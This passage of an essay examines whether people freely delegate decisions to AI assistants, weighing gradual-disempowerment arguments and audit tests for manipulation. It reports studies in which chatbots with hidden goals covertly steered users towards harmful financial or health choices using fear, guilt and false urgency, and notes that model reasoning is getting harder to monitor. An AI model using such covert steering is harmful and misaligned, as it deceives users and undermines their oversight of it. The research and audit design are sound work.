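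*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives more reason to hope that firms can coordinate. In its model, firms also earn more if they all keep their staff, and none can afford to rebuild its team alone once the others have automated. But under some conditions, firms rebuild if they expect demand to recover, so credible reassurance might be enough to get them to do so. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individuals, who adopt too much AI because they fear their output will fall below average.

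These models show that a trap is possible but don't establish that real firms are in one. They are also about replacing labour or raising output, and a firm can do either while its managers still make the important decisions. The reasoning applies to delegating those decisions when keeping a person in charge takes time or money that rivals no longer spend.

### Adequate options

Joseph Raz gives a reason to care about this pressure even though nobody intends it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. One of his examples is a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can choose when to eat and sleep but nothing more important. Another is a woman on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. She has great stamina and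 ingenuity, but every choice she makes is about staying alive. Neither has adequate options, whether or not another person put them there.

Raz does not require any particular option to stay available. A bookkeeper who would like to answer every email by hand doesn't lack autonomy just because clients prefer speed. Her options are probably adequate if she can serve clients who accept slower replies for somewhat less money, or take a different job that suits her. They may not be adequate if every way of earning a living requires her to let an agent speak and decide for her.

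The same test applies to Mira as a customer. Suppose so many people use assistants that her bank charges $10 a month for an account without one. The fee is an ordinary price for a less popular service. But if no bank would open an account for her unless an assistant could move her money, her signature would be weak evidence of what she wanted, however well she understood the form.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

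*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that pressures like these could lead humanity as a whole to lose its influence. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems become better substitutes, firms and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. The pressures reinforce each other, since companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it. Individuals might be unable to opt out without being cut off from much of the economy and culture around them.

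The argument that competitive pressure to delegate to AI is just ordinary competition is convincing when a business adopts a single tool, but less so when it hands over decisions. Few people would say that shopkeepers lost their autonomy when they began to accept cards because their rivals did, but those shopkeepers still decided how to run their shops.

Tom Davidson makes a different reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. He accepts that this could concentrate power among a few owners, but he thinks everyone would lose power only if the AI systems failed to do what people wanted. He adds that handing decisions to reliable systems might be very good, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. He also expects the problems to appear slowly enough for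 people to respond.

This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it offers little to the bookkeeper, who may not be one of the owners. It also assumes that people's preferences are a fixed standard for judging the handover. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that economic answers like this ignore where those preferences come from. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, a widespread wish to delegate may partly result from earlier delegation.

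Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that the scenario's feedback loops only ever make matters worse and its people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In the history of technology, people have organised, fought back and changed course. The parents who wanted a ban are a small example of such opposition, but they also show its limits, because they would still have bought the subscription while waiting for a rule.

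### Telling a trap from a choice

A low withdrawal rate doesn't show whether users delegate freely. If only 3% of an assistant's users revoke their permission each year, the rest may be satisfied or may find it too hard to leave. A provider or regulator could test this by making it easier for a random group to leave, for instance by offering them six months of human help at no extra cost. If 4% of that group left, most users probably wanted the assistant, but if 30% left, many had been staying because it was too hard to leave.

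Researchers could also directly measure the cost of refusing by comparing the incomes of bookkeepers who use agents with those of similar bookkeepers who don't, before and after agents became common. If refusers' incomes stayed level while users' incomes rose, agents would mainly have given people a new opportunity. If refusers' incomes fell as more of their rivals delegated, refusing would have become a worse option. Such a fall wouldn't by itself make bookkeepers' options inadequate, but a large one would support the complaint that they had to delegate.

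Neither measure shows whether people would prefer that nobody delegated. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked the equivalent question about social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. According to The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, students would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok, but the same users would pay an average of $24 to switch it off for themselves and everyone else on it at their campus. They valued access largely because others had it, and would have preferred the platform not to exist.

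Researchers could put the same two questions to people who delegate to AI agents. If the bookkeepers would pay to keep their agents even when rivals had none, and would pay to stop a general ban, they are making an ordinary market choice. If they would pay to keep their agents only while rivals have them, and would pay more for everyone to give them up, they are in a trap. Researchers should also ask the clients, since bookkeepers might favour a ban because slower service from everyone would let them charge more.

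## What oversight could detect

A bank, a regulator or an outside auditor cannot observe why Mira signed, but it can ask her questions, give her new information, take the assistant away for a while, or read what the assistant wrote to her. The evidence from each test matters a good deal on some accounts of free delegation and hardly at all on others.

| Test | What it measures | Account it serves best | What it misses |
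|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Whether she knows what she is permitting | Informed authorisation | Influence on someone who understands the form |
| Cooling-off period and renewal | Whether she goes on wanting the arrangement | Reflective endorsement | Influence that continues, or has already changed her |
| Disclosure of the influence, then a new decision | Whether she stands by the choice once she knows how she came to make it | Reflective endorsement | Beliefs that outlast the disclosure |
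| Independent advice | Whether she makes the same choice after talking to someone with no stake in it | Undue influence | Deference to the adviser |
| Trial withdrawal | How she manages without the assistant | Performance | How she came to delegate |
| Review of conversation logs | What the assistant wrote | Manipulation | What she would have done otherwise |

### Questions, delays and advice

A comprehension check takes little effort and would catch the default case immediately. If the bank asks Mira whether the assistant can sell her shares without checking with her and she says no, she has not authorised it to trade. The best questions are about consequences, such as how much she could lose and how she would stop the assistant, because people can repeat a form's wording without understanding it. The bank also has to limit retries. Someone who guesses at three questions with four possible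 answers each has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right, but she will eventually pass if she can keep trying.

In the self-doubt case, Mira would get full marks, but the bank might learn more by asking about the alternative to delegating, such as how many of her last 20 financial decisions turned out badly. If she says 15 and her records show 4, she signed because of a mistaken view of her own decisions. That would not prove that the assistant misled her, since many people underrate themselves. But the bank could ask customers the same question before they start using the assistant and again later, to see whether their answers become less accurate.

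A cooling-off period delays the permission for a few days, and a renewal rule ends it after, say, six months unless the customer confirms it. Renewal is more useful in the default case because it makes her decide, but silence is hard to interpret. Suppose the bank writes to 100 customers whose permission was on by default, and 35 renew, 10 decline and 55 do not answer. The bank has learned what only 45 of them want. Letting the other 55 permissions lapse could be a mistake, but it is a safer one than extending them, for the same reason that "off" is the safer default. In the self-doubt case, Mira would renew anyway if the messages were still arriving.

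Courts count independent advice as evidence that someone acted freely, but this is weak evidence if the person just defers to the adviser. An overseer could look for such deference in existing records by comparing similar customers whose advisers favour AI assistants with those whose advisers distrust them. If customers mostly do what their adviser prefers, their decisions after taking advice are poor evidence of what they want.

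Withdrawing the assistant for a trial period gives evidence about how well Mira manages without it and whether she misses it. Two months might include a dozen bills but no serious investment decision, so she could do well and still not know how she would handle a falling market. Wanting the assistant back doesn't show that the provider treated her properly in the first place.

Customers who leave for good should have a chance to say why. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students new to AI agents, examines whether users are dissatisfied because an agent makes errors or because it goes beyond what they thought they had authorised. The sample is tiny, but the question is a good one for an overseer to ask. "It kept making mistakes" is a complaint about performance, whereas "I never said it could do that" suggests that the permission was defective.

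### Disclosure followed by a new decision

The most direct test of endorsement is to tell Mira what the provider did and ask her to decide again, though the messages may have shaped the judgment she uses to decide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how serious that problem is. The researchers had 488 US adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had instructions to steer each person towards a harmful goal without revealing it, such as making high-risk decisions if the person asked about managing money. From the third reply onwards, about half the participants saw labels on manipulative replies. Clicking a label showed which tactic the chatbot had used and what hidden goal it might serve.

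Participants who saw no labels moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those who saw labels moved 3.3 points. The researchers then told everyone what the chatbot had been doing. Among people who had seen no labels, willingness to act on at least some of the advice fell only from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had seen labels, it ended at 2.81.

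Telling people the truth afterwards was therefore no substitute for warning them at the time, and someone who stands by her choice after full disclosure may still be under the influence she has just learned about. Some of the willingness that remains after disclosure may be reasonable, since even a bad adviser can say something useful. The experiment included no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the labels would also have put people off good advice. If so, an overseer could make almost any delegation fail this test by attaching enough warnings to it.

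Confidence is a poor guide too. Participants in both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

The overseer would learn more by disclosing the facts in stages. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers interviewed users of a chatbot and revealed its hidden strategies step by step, so they could first record how people understood the conversations. An overseer could ask Mira why she delegated, then show her the successes that the messages left out, then explain that the provider had chosen the messages to get her signature, asking for her decision after each step. If she withdrew on seeing her full record, she had lacked information. If she withdrew only on learning the provider's motive, her financial reasons for delegating might still hold, and she might willingly use another company's assistant.

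Mira's opinion of the provider doesn't determine whether she wants to keep the assistant. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants learned of a chatbot's hidden incentive and then rated how morally wrong it was. Mira could give the provider the worst possible rating and still want to keep the assistant.

### An experiment with three offers

None of these tests shows what Mira would have done if the provider had approached her differently, but an experiment can answer that question for a group. Suppose a provider randomly assigns each new customer one of three offers for the same permission. Some get a neutral offer that states what the permission does, and 30% of them delegate. Others also get relevant facts from a neutral source, such as how the assistant's results compare with those of people who manage their own money, and 45% delegate. The rest get the assistant's own pitch,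 and 50% delegate.

This example assumes that everyone who would delegate after either of the other offers would also delegate after the pitch. Of every 100 people who hear the pitch, 50 delegate, including 30 who would have accepted the neutral offer and 20 (40% of the 50) who would have refused it. If all 50 had known the facts, 45 would still have delegated and only 5 (10%) would have refused.

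Both figures are correct, though a critic of the provider would quote the 40% and the provider would quote the 10%. The 40% includes people the pitch persuaded by telling them something true and useful. The 10% is closer to manipulation as Tarsney defines it, by what well-informed people would endorse, but it may be too low if manipulation is defined by how an influence works. Some of the 45 may have had good reason to delegate but signed because the pitch frightened them, and Gorin and Renzo would still say that the provider had manipulated them.

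The delegation rate can also stay the same when who delegates and what they delegate change. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to an AI system from a pool that included poor ones. Partial information about the systems' quality did not change how often people delegated, but people who had it earned more than people who had none, except when the pool contained many poor systems. So even if the facts and the pitch had both produced a rate of 50%, the provider could not conclude that its pitch informed people as well as the facts did.

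### From a group to one person

If Mira delegated after the pitch, the data support a weaker conclusion than a 40% chance that she would have refused the neutral offer. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains why with the example of Ann, who took aspirin and whose headache went away. In a large trial on people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. To know whether the aspirin cured Ann, we would need to know whether she would have recovered anyway, and nobody can observe the same headache both with and without aspirin.

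The trial gives two totals but doesn't show how they overlap. Everyone who would recover without aspirin might also recover with it, or aspirin might prevent some of those recoveries and cure other people instead. So the probability that aspirin cured Ann could be anything from 60% to 100%.

The pitch might likewise put off people who dislike sales talk. In the most extreme case, all 30 people in 100 who would have accepted the neutral offer refuse after the pitch, which wins over 50 others. Everyone who delegated would then have refused the neutral offer. If *p*₀ is the proportion who delegate after the neutral offer and *p*₁ the larger proportion who delegate after the pitch, the share of the pitch's delegators who would have refused the neutral offer lies between

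1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ and (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁,

with an upper limit of 1 if the second figure is larger than that. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives these limits in general form. For the three offers, the share is between 40% and 100% compared with the neutral offer, and between 10% and 100% compared with the facts. Assuming that the pitch deters nobody gives the lowest value in each range.

Even if that assumption holds, the experiment doesn't show whether Mira is one of the 20 people who needed the pitch or one of the 30 who did not. A common argument in court is that an exposure that more than doubles the rate of an outcome probably caused it in the case at hand, because the lower limit on the probability that the exposure was the cause is then above 50%. The pitch raised delegation by only two-thirds, so Mira could not win on these figures alone. The provider could not use them to clear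 itself either, since the upper limit is 100%.

More information about Mira would help. Suppose she had turned down an AI assistant before, and that 5% of customers with that history accept the neutral offer, while 40% delegate after the pitch. Then at least 87.5% of those who delegate after the pitch would have refused the neutral offer. This is much better evidence about her, provided she resembles those customers in whatever else affects the decision.

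Dawid and colleagues show that group data can occasionally settle an individual case. The experiment found that only 30% of customers would delegate without the pitch. Suppose that, outside the experiment, customers choose whether to hear the pitch or see only the neutral offer, and 30% of all customers skip the pitch and delegate. Those are then all the customers who would delegate without the pitch, so anyone who heard it and delegated would not have done so otherwise. An overseer is unlikely to find figures that match this exactly.

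### False alarms in conversation logs

Reviewers can read what the assistant wrote in the logs without waiting for someone to complain. But serious cases are rare, so most of the cases flagged by even an accurate classifier will be false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of Claude conversations, or 760 in a million, as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of these severe conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity).

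| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 722 | 49,962 | 50,684 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 949,278 | 949,316 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1.4% of the flags are right. For half of them to be right, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.93%.

The 95% figures are assumptions. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used must have a specificity far above 95%, because it labelled only 0.076% of conversations severe. But if it mislabelled just one in 2,500 harmless conversations as severe, about half of its severe labels would be wrong.

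A second reviewer would reduce false alarms. If that reviewer examined every flagged conversation, was as accurate as the classifier, and made unrelated mistakes, about 22% of the conversations flagged twice would be severe. The gain would probably be smaller if both reviewers were similar language models, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The overseer could also search where problems are more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, and if the classifier were equally accurate at finding those, 62% of its flags there would be correct.

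Reviewers also have to agree on what they are looking for. When two DISARM researchers separately labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them. Smith and colleagues therefore took their experiment's labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outside overseer would not normally have. A model's visible reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence of its aims, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

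### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Counting manipulative tactics would be a reasonable way to review logs if conversations with more tactics influenced people more. Google DeepMind tested this with its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

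In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then read cards that favoured one of the funds. Others discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges. In one version, the model had a hidden goal of promoting one fund and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. In another, it was also told to use manipulative tactics. Participants then divided the money again and decided whether to risk a bonus of about a dollar on their strategy. The other studies were similar, except that participants could give up part of their bonus to support a campaign on the policy or to try a food supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

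The table gives the percentage of people who switched sides, among those who at first leaned against the promoted option, and the percentage of all participants who committed money.

| Subject and outcome | Slanted cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Public policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
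| Public policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the most effect in finance, where both versions clearly beat the cards on both outcomes, though neither made people significantly more likely to ask to meet a financial adviser. In public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition (39% and 40%, compared with 34%), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version with instructions to manipulate got more people to switch than the cards did, and neither had a detectable effect on spending.

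One of the health results gives some reason to think that a pitch may put some people off. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement or had no preference, the cards strengthened the preference of 58%, compared with 50% for the model with only a hidden goal. Participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so the differences between topics may partly come from the materials.

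The researchers then had a language model look for eight tactics in the public policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal, which nobody had asked to use such tactics. Using them more than three times as often brought no significant gain on any of the four outcomes measured in public policy. In finance and health, the model told to manipulate did better on some outcomes, but the researchers did not count tactics there.

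People changed their beliefs and behaviour less after conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more after conversations in which it disparaged some group or cast doubt on the people around them or on institutions such as the news media. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a reviewer who ranked conversations by how many tactics they contained could spend a lot of time on failed attempts at manipulation.

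The automated judge was also less reliable on difficult cases. It matched expert labels on 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of mostly borderline cases. Rater errors may explain some of that disagreement, since experts agreed with the judge more often than with the raters.

Participants' impressions would not have revealed the manipulation. In finance, they rated the model about 3.8 out of 5 for prioritizing good decisions on their part, whether or not it had instructions to manipulate them. They also took a quiz on how the bonus worked before deciding whether to risk it, so understanding the terms evidently did not protect them from influence.

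Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act or commit money. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether AI manipulates people more effectively in one country than in another.

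The evaluation's main gap is that no participants talked to a balanced model. Some of the rise from 35% to 62% in finance may have come from having a conversation at all, since people could ask about the funds. Akbulut and colleagues call the effect "persuasive efficacy" because it may include honest persuasion. They could have estimated how many people switched only because of the slant by having another group discuss the same choice with a balanced model. The facts serve the same purpose in the experiment with three offers.

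### Who should run the tests

The provider can run most of these tests more easily than anyone else because it holds the logs and controls the offers, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. It could decide the outcome of the three-offer experiment just by choosing which facts to show. If it left trading losses out of the "relevant facts" and 49% of the group shown those facts delegated instead of 45%, the minimum share who would have refused would fall from 10% to 2%. Mira's bank has her full financial record, but it may receive part of the assistant's fees.

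In a better arrangement, a regulator or consumer group could write the neutral offer and the facts, and decide in advance how to analyse the results. The provider would assign customers to the offers at random, and an auditor would get the data directly. A company that tests its own product can at least publish its testing protocols, as Google DeepMind did, so that others can repeat the work.

More informative tests also tend to need more private data. To discover that the messages left out Mira's successes, a reviewer has to compare months of conversations with her bank records. Those records might show what she owes, which relatives ask her for money and what she has told the assistant about her health. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) gives audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks.

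Sharma and colleagues limited the intrusion by having a language model summarise groups of similar conversations. This works well for measuring how common a pattern is, but Mira would not learn from a summary of hundreds of conversations that hers was among them.

Auditors could avoid using real customers' data by opening accounts for invented customers with complete financial histories and watching what the assistant tells those customers over several months. The auditors would know everything in the records, so they could spot what the assistant left out. They would not learn how real people respond, and the assistant might behave differently if it recognised the accounts as tests. Mira could also keep her own logs and choose who reviews them, though in the self-doubt case she would see no reason to ask anyone.

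### Overseers who dislike the choice

An overseer who thinks Mira's choice foolish could keep testing her and treat every result as evidence that she did not choose freely. If she did badly on the quiz, the overseer would say that she had not understood. If she did well, the overseer would say that the messages must have influenced her, and if she stood by her decision after full disclosure, that they must have influenced her deeply.

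The overseer is right not to rely on Mira's word alone. To guard against its own bias, though, it should say beforehand what would show that a delegation was freely chosen. It might require that Mira understands the powers she is granting, that her view of her own record is roughly accurate, that the assistant's messages describe that record fairly, and that she keeps the permission after learning how the provider presented it. In the comparison case, her delegation would meet all four requirements, so an auditor who still wanted to stop her would be objecting to her choice and not to how she made it.

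Reviewers should also read the messages without knowing whether the customer signed or how her investments performed. Otherwise, they could mistake an ordinary message for manipulation because she lost money, or mistake manipulation for good advice because she made a large gain.

The overseer should examine refusals too. In the experiment with three offers, 70 people in every 100 refuse the neutral offer, and at least 15 of those 70, more than a fifth, would accept if they knew the facts. These people also lack information that would change their decision, but someone who worries only about people being too willing to use AI would not look for them. The same standards should apply to influence that the overseer likes. For example, a public campaign against AI assistants could dwell on customers' losses as selectively as Mira's messages dwell on hers.

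Prégent and Grinbaum observe that protective measures often clash with respect for people's autonomy. The clash is sharpest if an overseer cancels permissions based on group evidence. If the pitch deters nobody, 60% of those who delegated after it would have accepted the neutral offer, and cancelling every permission would overrule them too. The overseer could instead make the provider change the pitch, and ask everyone who signed after hearing it to decide again after seeing the facts. To cancel Mira's permission against her wishes, the overseer should have evidence about her in particular, and it should let her grant the permission again after some time away from the messages.
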